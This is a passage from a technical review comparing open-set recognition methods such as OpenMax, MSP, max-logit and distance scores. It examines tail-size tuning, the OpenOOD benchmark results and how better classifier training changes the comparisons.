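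They then used their own plot of these results to choose the tail sizes for their main comparison of rejection rates, and reported almost 10 percentage points better accuracy on unknown images than OpenMax. When they repeated Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiment, they saw no obvious improvement. On the digits, a softmax classifier trained on the same generated examples, with an ordinary probability threshold and no Weibull fit, did about as well as OpenMax.

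In *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification*, Shu, Xu and Liu (2018) compared their own classifier with OpenMax. They tried OpenMax tail sizes from 0 to 2,000 in steps of 20 on four validation classes of handwritten characters, and 1,000 worked best. Each of their character classes has 2,400 training images, so this tail covers at least 42% of a class.

| | Digits, tail 20 | Digits, tail 1,000 | Characters, tail 20 | Characters, tail 1,000 |
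|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unknown images rejected | 2.6% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 23.9% |
| Average F-score over all classes | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.789 | 0.803 |

On the characters, the larger tail more than tripled the share of unknown images that OpenMax rejected, but raised the average F-score by only 0.014. On the digits, OpenMax still rejected just over 4% of the unknown images, while Shu and colleagues' own classifier rejected 82%.

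A result as poor as 4% is reason to suspect the set-up. Shu and colleagues describe the tail size as the OpenMax parameter that needs tuning, whereas Bendale and Boult also tune the number of revised ranks and the confidence threshold. If OpenMax ran without a suitable confidence threshold, it could reject an image only when "unknown" scored higher than every known class, and no choice of tail size would fully make up for that.

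Neither group's result contradicts the optimal tail size of 20 on ImageNet, because the networks, class sizes and measures all differ. But 20 clearly isn't a safe default for other data, and a search from 10 to 50 would have missed the improvement at 1,000.

Developers know their own code, so their ablations are decent evidence of which way a setting moves the results and whether a component contributes anything within their system. The ablations are much weaker evidence that a method beats other methods, because the developers choose the test data and the range of settings, and have more reason to keep tuning their own method than the baseline. People who promote a rival method have the opposite incentive. The independent grid searches by Bisgin and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues are therefore better evidence of which method performs best.

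### MetaMax and its flat response

MetaMax fits its Weibull distributions to the logits that training images give to the wrong classes, where OpenMax uses distances. Its equivalent of the tail size, q, is the number of highest such logits in each fit. Lyu and colleagues varied q on CIFAR-10:

| q | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7111 | 0.9388 |
| 5 | 0.7111 | 0.9388 |
| 10 | 0.7111 | 0.9388 |
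| 20 | 0.7114 | 0.9388 |
| 30 | 0.7109 | 0.9387 |

They conclude that the method is very robust to this setting, which is true over the tiny range they tried. With six known classes of 5,000 training images each, every class supplies about 25,000 of these logits, so a q of 30 covers 0.12% of them. To cover the same share as OpenMax's tail of 20 on ImageNet, q would have to be about 400.

The table can also be read as evidence against Lyu and colleagues' argument for MetaMax, which is that more data points give more accurate Weibull parameters and that this accuracy improves the results. Two data points barely constrain the shape of a Weibull distribution. By the standard error formula given earlier, the estimate would be off by about 55%. If a fit to two logits works as well as a fit to 30, the exact fit can hardly matter to the score.

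They also compared MetaMax with OpenMax and softmax on three networks. These are the F1 scores for DenseNet, the network they used for the table above:

| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

The ranking of the methods was the same on the other two networks. Across all 12 combinations of network and dataset, OpenMax beat softmax by 0.07 to 0.14, and MetaMax beat OpenMax by 0.02 to 0.07.

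OpenMax had a large lead over a softmax baseline that may have had no way to reject anything. Lyu and colleagues report that the baseline's ROC curve for the unknown class lies exactly on the line for random guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown years earlier that a threshold on the softmax probability normally does much better.

The digit score fits the same explanation. Suppose a perfect classifier of six digits never rejects, and the images of the other four digits spread evenly over its answers. Each known digit then has a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75, while "unknown" has an F1 of zero. The average over the seven classes is 0.64, almost exactly the reported 0.644. For TinyImageNet, where unknown classes outnumber known ones by nine to one, the same calculation gives a far lower score than the reported one, so the match on digits is not conclusive. Still, these tables are poor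 evidence that OpenMax beats a softmax threshold. The paper's AUROC comparison provides no evidence on this question, because it compares MetaMax with nine other methods but not with softmax or OpenMax.

Lyu and colleagues' concern about scarce data matters more in fields where labels are expensive. Liu, Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Image Classification With Unknown Classes Using Multitask Deep Learning*, classify land cover from images that record up to several hundred wavelengths per pixel. They sometimes have only 5 to 20 labelled examples per class, so a tail of 20 could include every example in the class. Instead of fitting each class separately, they train a network to reconstruct its input, then fit a single extreme value distribution to the largest reconstruction errors from all classes together. This gives the fit more data but loses the separate scaling of each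 class that motivated OpenMax's design.

### Drones: tail size as a threshold

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, identify drones from their radio signals. Their data contain 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus background noise as a 25th class. They treat 20 of these classes as known and five as unknown.

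Like Ge and colleagues, they generate artificial signals and train the network to label some of them unknown. But they retrain only the last layer, because retraining the whole network makes the artificial signals too easy to tell from real ones. OpenMax then revises the scores.

Gao and colleagues' system has no confidence threshold, so it rejects a signal only when "unknown" gets the highest score. They call the tail size their only tunable parameter and use it as other systems use a threshold, because a larger tail moves more of the score to "unknown". They tried several values on validation data and kept one that balanced accuracy on known and unknown signals. This requires validation data that contains unknown signals or a stand-in for them, so the tail size is chosen using information that isn't available when a threshold is set on known signals alone.

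| | Known signals classified correctly | Unknown signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 95.23% | 93.84% |
| Ge and colleagues' method | 95.29% | 93.12% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 95.12% | 96.08% |

All three rows use the same feature network design. The new method rejects 2.24 percentage points more of the unknown signals than OpenMax, and its accuracy on known signals is 0.11 points lower. This is a good trade if OpenMax was also run at its best tail size. Gao and colleagues also rank methods by the gap between the two accuracies, which is 0.96 points for their method and 1.39 for OpenMax. This measure is less convincing because they chose the tail size to balance the two accuracies.

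Other parts of the system mattered far more than the version of OpenMax. Before training, Gao and colleagues removed the parts of the recordings that contained only background noise. Without this step, their method rejected 65.04% of unknown signals, 31 points less than with it. Replacing their feature network with a plain ResNet led to a drop of almost 5 points. They did not test a threshold on the softmax probability or on the largest logit, so the study can't show whether the Weibull fit was needed with features this good.

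### WiFi devices: which examples enter the fit

In *C2T-OpenMax* (September 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues changed which training examples can supply distances for the fit, whereas other authors changed how many distances enter it. They identify WiFi devices by small hardware imperfections that affect the signal. To prepare the network for new locations, they add simulated variations of each training signal, some so distorted that the network still names the right device but with little confidence.

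Standard OpenMax includes every correctly classified example, so the distorted signals can pull the class mean away from typical examples and stretch the tail. Zhang and colleagues keep an example only if the network gives its true class a probability above 0.8. They recompute the mean from the remaining examples and fit the Weibull distribution to the largest 5% of their distances from it. Using a percentage instead of a fixed count makes the tail cover the same share of every class, whatever its size.

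A second change affects the training of the network. An extra term in the loss, called center loss, penalises features that lie far from the center of their class. Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with 12 known and seven unknown devices:

| | Accuracy on known and unknown signals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original OpenMax | 83.60% | 0.902 |
| With center loss | 88.25% | 0.953 |
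| With screened examples | 90.73% | 0.975 |
| With both | 95.91% | 0.991 |

Screening doesn't change the network, so the gain of 7.13 percentage points in the third row comes entirely from the choice of examples for the means and the fits. A better rejection threshold can't explain the whole gain, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose.

It is unclear what the screening improved. Removing distorted signals gives a cleaner class mean, which would also help a plain distance threshold. It probably also shortens the largest distances, so OpenMax starts to penalise signals closer to the mean, much as it would with a larger tail. Testing a plain threshold on the distance to the screened mean, and original OpenMax with several tail sizes, would help to separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues report only one confidence cutoff and one tail percentage.

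Bisgin and colleagues' multiplier κ corrects in the opposite direction, for training examples that cluster too tightly. In the WiFi data, simulated variations had already spread the training examples out, perhaps too far. The right correction seems to depend on how the spread of the training data compares with that of the test data, and a fixed tail size cannot adjust for that difference.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues compared the original OpenMax directly with MSP, using 15 known and four unknown devices. They chose the rejection threshold without using any unknown devices. MSP was more accurate in five of the eight groups of locations, and OpenMax in the other three. Average accuracy was 77.6% for MSP and 77.2% for OpenMax, and the difference was at most 1.3 percentage points in any group. The original OpenMax was a baseline here, so Zhang and colleagues had no obvious reason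 to favour either method.

Their modified version beat MSP in all eight groups, by 1.2 to 20.3 points. Part of that lead comes from center loss, which changes the network itself. Training with center loss might have improved MSP too, but the ablation tests that network only with OpenMax.

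## Comparisons under shared benchmark code: OpenOOD

Most of the experiments described so far came from people with a method of their own to test, and each team prepared its own networks and data. OpenOOD is an open-source library that runs dozens of methods on the same trained networks and test images. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling whether an input belongs to any known class, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, treat as essentially the same goal as open-set recognition. (They are a different team from the one that studied WiFi devices.)

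Shared code doesn't make the comparison perfectly neutral. Dan Hendrycks, who helped invent both MSP and max-logit, worked on the first version of OpenOOD. Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, who helped invent the nearest-neighbour score described below, worked on both versions. None of OpenMax's inventors took part. But anyone can rerun the code, which isn't possible for most of the earlier comparisons.

### What the benchmark holds constant

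Version 1.5 has four main benchmarks, each named after its known classes. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 of the ImageNet classes), the team trained a ResNet-18 three times with the ordinary classification loss. For ImageNet-1K (all 1,000 classes), they used one published ResNet-50. Every postprocessor scores the same networks, so a better classifier can't explain any difference between OpenMax and MSP.

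The unknown images come from other datasets. They are either "near" unknowns, which resemble the known classes, or "far" unknowns, which are easier to tell apart from them.

| Known classes | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Unknowns for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
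| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | Other images from OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR benchmarks, the groups depend on what the images show. Similarity is hard to judge with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so for that benchmark the team grouped the datasets by how well existing methods detected them, and "near" partly means hard to detect.

The separate validation images are an important improvement on older practice, in which some researchers chose settings using the test images. But settings chosen on Tiny ImageNet should favour near unknowns in the CIFAR benchmarks, and settings chosen on OpenImage-O should favour far unknowns in the ImageNet benchmarks.

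### Version 1

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, compared 35 methods and included four open-set benchmarks, each made by dividing the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown. These are the AUROC scores, in percent, with the numbers of known and unknown classes in the headings:

| | MNIST digits (6/4) | CIFAR-10 (6/4) | CIFAR-100 (50/50) | Tiny ImageNet (20/180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
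| OpenMax | 97.3 | 84.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| MSP | 96.2 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| Max-logit | 98.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 75.5 |

OpenMax beat MSP only on digits, and max-logit beat OpenMax on all four. When the unknown images came from other datasets, OpenMax again beat MSP with digits as the known classes, but did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for both near and far unknowns.

MSP led OpenMax by 69.3 to 66.0 on the four near datasets for ImageNet. This result is worse for OpenMax than the scores suggest, because one of those datasets, ImageNet-O, should have handicapped MSP, much as the fooling images did in Bendale and Boult's experiment. ImageNet-O's makers built it to defeat MSP on a ResNet-50, the same type of network that Yang and colleagues used.

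The version 1 CIFAR-100 figures for OpenMax are suspect. Its AUROC for far unknowns rose from 63.1 to 79.5 in version 1.5, while MSP's hardly changed (77.6 to 77.8). Only one of the four far datasets changed between versions, and OpenMax would have had to score about 65 points higher on the new one for the swap to explain the whole rise. A bug or a problem with the trained network is more likely, especially as Yang and colleagues ran each method only once. Version 1.5 fixed some implementation bugs and repeated the training, so its figures deserve more weight.

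### OpenMax against MSP in version 1.5

These are the AUROC scores for near unknowns in *OpenOOD v1.5*, in percent, with the standard deviation over the three training runs. ImageNet-1K has no standard deviation because there was only one network. The last three rows are distance scores, explained further down.

| Near unknowns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
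| OpenMax | 87.62 ± 0.29 | 76.41 ± 0.25 | 80.27 ± 0.10 | 74.77 |
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 76.02 |
| Max-logit | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 81.05 ± 0.07 | 82.90 ± 0.04 | 76.46 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 80.18 ± 0.15 | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 71.10 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 58.69 ± 0.09 | 61.93 ± 0.51 | 55.44 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 80.15 ± 0.11 | 82.57 ± 0.25 | 76.99 |

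And for far unknowns:

| Far unknowns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 89.62 ± 0.19 | 79.48 ± 0.41 | 90.20 ± 0.17 | 89.26 |
| MSP | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 85.23 |
| Max-logit | 91.10 ± 0.89 | 79.67 ± 0.57 | 91.11 ± 0.19 | 89.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 82.40 ± 0.17 | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 90.18 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.72 ± 1.36 | 69.39 ± 1.39 | 74.72 ± 0.26 | 74.25 |
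| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.20 ± 0.21 | 82.92 ± 0.42 | 88.06 ± 0.34 | 86.38 |

OpenMax has a lower AUROC than MSP for all four sets of near unknowns and a higher one for three of the four sets of far unknowns. Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. With three runs per method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of a gap is roughly √((s₁² + s₂²)/3):

| OpenMax minus MSP | Gap | Standard error |
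|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | −0.41 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, near | −3.86 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet-200, near | −3.07 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, far | −1.11 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, far | +1.72 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-200, far | +0.07 | 0.11 |

This calculation treats the two methods' runs as independent, although both methods scored the same three networks. The gap between them within each network would be a better guide, but the published table gives only averages and standard deviations.

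MSP's leads for near unknowns on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 are far too large to be due to chance in training. For far unknowns, OpenMax's lead on CIFAR-100 and MSP's lead on CIFAR-10 are probably real too. The other two comparisons are effectively ties. On ImageNet-1K, MSP leads by 1.25 points for near unknowns and OpenMax by 4.03 for far ones. Retraining changed both methods' ImageNet-200 scores by only a tenth or two of a point, so the ImageNet-1K gaps are probably larger than retraining would cause, but results from one network can't confirm this.

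The standard deviations also don't reflect how the results depend on the choice of test datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* averages AUROC over the datasets in each group, so one dataset can decide the result. *RankOOD* (2026), which compares a new way to train classifiers with the methods in OpenOOD, reports the scores for each dataset. It labels one benchmark "TinyImageNet", but the test sets and scores are those of ImageNet-200. On that benchmark, OpenMax scores higher than MSP on textures (90.2 to 88.4) but lower on iNaturalist (92.3 to 92.8) and OpenImage-O (88.1 to 89.2). The two methods tie on far unknowns because OpenMax's higher score on close-up patterns offsets its lower scores on the two datasets of ordinary photographs.

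*RankOOD* also reports the most recent OpenMax results under this code, but its averages and standard deviations match the 2023 ones to the last digit, so they are not a replication. The OpenMax figures for ImageNet in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) likewise match those in version 1.

### Where the lead on far unknowns comes from

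OpenMax's best result is its 4-point lead over MSP on ImageNet-1K, but max-logit scores slightly higher there, with 89.57 to OpenMax's 89.26. Max-logit requires no fitting, distance calculation or tuning. It beats OpenMax in seven of the eight comparisons, and OpenMax leads by 0.10 in the other, on CIFAR-10.

The structure of OpenMax offers a likely explanation. Even if the Weibull fit does nothing, the extra "unknown" class restores some of the information about logit size that softmax discards. Suppose that every outlier probability F is zero. OpenMax then leaves all the logits alone and gives "unknown" a logit of 0, so the probability of "unknown" is

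p_unknown = 1 / (1 + Σ_c exp(z_c))

This probability falls as the logits of the known classes rise. An implementation that uses it as the outlier score would rank inputs in the same order as the energy score, another simple postprocessor, defined as log Σ_c exp(z_c). The energy score gets 89.47 for far unknowns on ImageNet-1K, also just above OpenMax.

So OpenMax could beat MSP by 4 points without the Weibull fit improving its results. This doesn't prove the fit contributed nothing, because its effects on different images might have cancelled out. But anyone who compares OpenMax only with MSP could easily credit the fit with an improvement that comes from the size of the logits.

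The revision seems to hurt detection of near unknowns. On CIFAR-100, thresholding the maximum logit gives an AUROC of 81.05, while OpenMax, starting from the same logits, gives 76.41. One possible reason is that near unknowns often lie inside the Weibull shift, where F is zero, so the penalty falls mostly on unusual images of known classes. Similar classes in the lower ranks could add to the damage, as in the earlier example with dog breeds. Lafon and colleagues describe a related difference between simpler scores, in which distance-based densities work well on far unknowns and logit-based scores do better on near ones.

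### Distances without a Weibull fit

The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th closest training example, with all feature vectors scaled to the same length. It uses no class means, logits or per-class scales, yet it beats OpenMax in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about 3 points. It loses the other, near unknowns on ImageNet-1K, by 3.67 points.

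The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the closest class mean, but counts a deviation as larger if the training features rarely vary in that direction:

d² = min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. OpenMax beats this score by 10 to 19 points everywhere except on CIFAR-10.

The relative Mahalanobis score suggests that this result is not evidence for OpenMax's separate Weibull for each class, because a distance score can compete with OpenMax without fitting the tail of each class. The relative score subtracts a background distance, computed from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so that features unusual for every class count for less. This correction improves the Mahalanobis result by more than 20 points for near unknowns on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, and the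 corrected score beats OpenMax in six of the eight comparisons.

OpenOOD doesn't include the simplest alternative to OpenMax, a threshold on the distance to the class mean. The closest method it includes is SHE, which stores one template per class and compares each input with it. OpenMax scores higher than SHE in six of the eight comparisons, though the two ImageNet-200 gaps are under half a point. In the other two, SHE leads by 2.5 points for near unknowns on CIFAR-100 and by 1.7 for far unknowns on ImageNet-1K. SHE has no Weibull fit, but it may also differ from OpenMax in the layer and distance measure it uses, so these results can't isolate the effect of the fit.

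OpenMax has one practical advantage over the nearest-neighbour score, which is that it can need less storage. It stores only a mean and three Weibull parameters for each class, whereas a nearest-neighbour search may need the features of every training image. For ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, those features take up about 10 gigabytes, with 2,048 numbers for each of 1.2 million images. But OpenMax was slow in version 1, taking 473 seconds on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 85 for nearest neighbours, 77 for MSP and 57 for max-logit.

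### Which version of OpenMax?

Neither OpenOOD paper states the tail size, the number of revised ranks or the distance measure behind its OpenMax results. In version 1, when a method needed tuning, Yang and colleagues tried only the five most common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. The version 1.5 code can search a list of settings automatically, but the OpenOOD instructions say this search is off by default. The version 1.5 paper doesn't report whether the team turned it on for OpenMax, or which values it would have covered.

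The instructions also include installing libMR, the library that Bendale and Boult used, so the fitting step is probably close to the original. Other libraries depart slightly from the original settings. For example, pytorch-ood defaults to a tail size of 25, ten revised ranks and Euclidean distance.

Without a documented search over settings, the OpenMax entry is best read as the result of one reasonable configuration. It is a fair test of what a user gets by running the supplied code. Its wins are informative because careful tuning would normally make them larger, but its losses are harder to interpret because they could come from the method or its settings.

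The tail size alone could matter a good deal here. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so a tail of 20 would be 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class and 4% of a CIFAR-100 class. OpenMax's biggest loss to MSP came on CIFAR-100. A tail too long for the small classes could explain this, but so could the dataset's many similar classes.

These results therefore don't rule out that a well-tuned OpenMax beats MSP or max-logit. Bisgin and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues tested that possibility by tuning OpenMax for each network. The OpenOOD results do show that adding a Weibull fit doesn't reliably help by default.

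### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. On FPR95, which looks at a single threshold, OpenMax does better. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats unknown images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of known images that a system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. *RankOOD* gives these figures, in percent (lower is better):

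| FPR95 | OpenMax | MSP | Max-logit | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 43.6 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 56.6 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 63.5 | 54.8 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 29.7 | 31.7 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 54.5 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 33.1 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 27.3 |

OpenMax beats both MSP and max-logit for all three sets of far unknowns, and for near unknowns on CIFAR-10. Its leads over MSP on CIFAR-10 are within the variation between training runs, but its leads for far unknowns on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 are larger than that variation. Its lead over max-logit on CIFAR-10 is large, at 18 points for near unknowns and 12 for far ones. The size of the logits can't explain that lead, so distance probably helps at this threshold. Nearest neighbours do better than OpenMax in five of the six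 rows, which again suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a Weibull fit.

None of these error rates is low. On CIFAR-100, when OpenMax is set to reject 95% of far unknowns, it also rejects more than half of the images it should recognise.

Version 1 instead treated known images as the positive class, so its FPR95 figures aren't comparable with these. For far unknowns on version 1's ImageNet benchmark, Lafon and colleagues list an FPR95 of 55.0% for OpenMax and 57.8% for MSP, although MSP had the higher AUROC. OpenMax's lower FPR95 came entirely from handwritten digits. On textures, the only other dataset in the group, OpenMax was worse than MSP on both measures.

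The benchmark's known images are also cleaner than those a deployed system would receive. Version 1.5 has two "full-spectrum" benchmarks that add blurred, restyled or newly collected images of the known classes, which a good system should still accept. On ImageNet-1K, adding these images lowers MSP's AUROC for near unknowns from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lose more than 10 points. Such images could easily count as outliers under a Weibull fitted to the distances of clean training images, so a tail size that works on the standard benchmark may be too strict on the full-spectrum one.

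AUROC and FPR95 don't measure whether an accepted image gets the right label. This matters particularly for OpenMax because its revision can change the top class. Version 1.5 lists the same accuracy for every postprocessor on a given dataset, such as 77.25% on CIFAR-100. That figure presumably describes the classifier's original answers, so it wouldn't show any labels that OpenMax changed. Version 1 listed 56.1% for OpenMax and 77.1% for MSP on the same dataset. The bug suspected in the version 1 results could explain some or all of that difference, as could counting "unknown" as a wrong answer for a known image. If the difference reflects real behaviour, OpenMax lost the correct answer on about one in five known images.

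## Better-trained classifiers as baselines

OpenOOD holds the networks constant and varies the score. Vaze and colleagues mostly did the opposite in *Open-Set Recognition*, a 2022 conference paper whose subtitle asks whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need. A closed-set classifier is one trained only to sort known classes. Their argument has three steps:

1. The more accurate a classifier is on known classes, the better it rejects unknown ones.
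2. The softmax baselines in earlier papers came from undertrained networks, so some of the lead that newer methods claimed over them may come from better training.
3. A well-trained classifier with a threshold on its largest logit should therefore do about as well as the specialised methods.

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, argued against relying on a threshold on an ordinary classifier. They argued that networks are so overconfident that known and unknown images both get probabilities close to 1, and that one threshold can't suit every kind of unknown. For example, a bird-and-cat classifier with a threshold that rejects vehicles may still accept tigers.

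### Accuracy and rejection

Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in three ways on benchmarks ranging from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet. One used ordinary training with an MSP score. The other two used versions of ARPL, which learns points representing what each class is not and scores images by their distance from those points. Accuracy on known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across the averaged results.

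That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unfamiliar digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. The correlation could therefore be high even if better training on any one dataset did not improve rejection.

Comparisons within one dataset are better evidence. The ImageNet comparison used ready-made networks of several designs, tested on 1,000 unknown classes chosen to resemble the known ones and 1,000 chosen to differ from them. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

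Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020) reported some earlier evidence of this pattern in *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* They trained ResNets of 10 to 152 layers, and others of varying width, on 500 ImageNet classes. The larger networks were more accurate and also better at rejecting images from the other 500 classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. With unlimited data, the usual training loss would produce a calibrated classifier, so they expect networks with lower test error to be better calibrated. Low confidence would then be a more reliable warning.

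This explanation is not very convincing, because a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on images of dogs and still label a toaster as a poodle with 99% confidence. Roady and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deeper and wider networks were more accurate but often worse calibrated, yet in their own tests such networks rejected unknown inputs more reliably. The length of the feature vectors, discussed below, is a more plausible explanation.

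### What training added on TinyImageNet

Papers that included a softmax baseline on TinyImageNet almost always reported its AUROC as 57.7%, where random guessing gets 50%. The figure comes from a 2018 comparison in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, by Neal, Olson and colleagues. According to Vaze and colleagues, the public code for that comparison trains each network for only 30 epochs (passes through the training images).

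Vaze and colleagues started with 100 epochs of training and improved the procedure step by step, using 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above unless it replaces them. All figures are percentages.

| Change | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Area under the CCR–FPR curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 | 51.4 |
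| Max-logit instead of MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
| 200 epochs, smoothly falling learning rate | 77.7 | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| CutOut (hides a patch of each image) | 77.6 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| RandAugment (random distortions) instead | 79.8 | 76.6 | 67.3 |
| 600 epochs, with two restarts of the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| Warm-up (learning rate starts low) | 82.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 74.3 |
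| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 |

Switching to max-logit added 0.7 points of AUROC, and the training changes made before ensembling added another 13.4. The strengths of the augmentation and smoothing were chosen by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, so this tuning required no images of unknown classes, unlike choosing an OpenMax tail size by AUROC.

Accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, though. The move to 200 epochs raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2, while label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6. Label smoothing trains the network toward a target below 100% for the right class. The setting here was an extreme 0.9, which under the usual definition means a target of 14.5% for the right class and 4.5% for each of the other 19. That probably changes how the network spreads its logits, beyond making it more accurate.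 On the other small benchmarks, the best setting was no smoothing.

### The OpenMax figures came from the old networks

The resulting AUROC comparison, in percent and without ensembles, looks devastating for OpenMax:

| Benchmark | Old MSP | OpenMax | Improved MSP | Improved max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 89.4 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
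| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 57.6 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| Average | 79.0 | 79.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 |

(CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100.)

All six OpenMax figures in Vaze and colleagues' comparison match those that Neal and colleagues published in 2018. Vaze and colleagues retrained two other methods with their improved recipe, but not OpenMax. The 24-point gap between OpenMax and max-logit on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects differences in both the networks and the scores, and most of it probably comes from the networks. Improved training raised MSP by an average of 13.9 points, and switching to max-logit added 1.7 more.

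The fair comparison in this table is between its first two columns, because Neal and colleagues ran MSP and OpenMax on the same networks. OpenMax was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Its largest lead was 1.8 points, on CIFAR-10, where results varied by about 4 points between random choices of the known classes. Both methods were tested on the same choices, so the gap itself may have varied less. The networks were also weak, with 80.1% accuracy on six CIFAR-10 classes.

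Neal and colleagues used OpenMax with a tail size of 20, which gave the best AUROC in their grid search. They replaced the rank weight with a constant 1, so lower-ranked classes received the full penalty. In their view, datasets with fewer than 1,000 classes don't need the weighting. They also ranked images by the probability of "unknown".

OpenMax would presumably have improved with the network, since its logits and distances both come from the network. In the first version of OpenOOD, with the same numbers of known and unknown classes, OpenMax scored almost 15 points higher than in this table on CIFAR-10 and over 12 points higher on TinyImageNet, though still below MSP. So the table is strong evidence that training matters, but it provides almost no information about whether the Weibull fit would help a well-trained network.

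The two methods that Vaze and colleagues did retrain show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of other methods. The stronger version of ARPL had a published 14-point lead over the old MSP baseline. With improved training for both, its average was 0.03 points below max-logit's. Neal and colleagues' own method, which trains on generated images of unknown classes, had beaten the old MSP on all six benchmarks, but after retraining it scored below the improved MSP on every one.

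Zhou and colleagues' method adds an extra output that learns to act as a threshold for each image. Its published scores are also lower than those of the improved max-logit on all five benchmarks they share, including 69.3 to 83.0 on TinyImageNet, even though it uses a larger network. Overconfidence evidently doesn't stop a simple score from ranking images well. This comparison doesn't address their other complaint, that no single threshold suits every kind of unknown, because AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold.

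### A direct test on ImageNet

Roady and colleagues compared OpenMax with MSP on the same network, a ResNet-18 that correctly classifies 78% of images from its 500 known classes. They also tested ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax, and slightly alters the input image to raise the network's confidence. The table gives the area under the CCR–FPR curve for ordinary training and for training that also used indoor scenes as a negative class.

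| Training | Unknown images | MSP | OpenMax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random noise | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.787 |
| Ordinary | Outdoor scenes | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| Ordinary | Other 500 ImageNet classes | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.714 |
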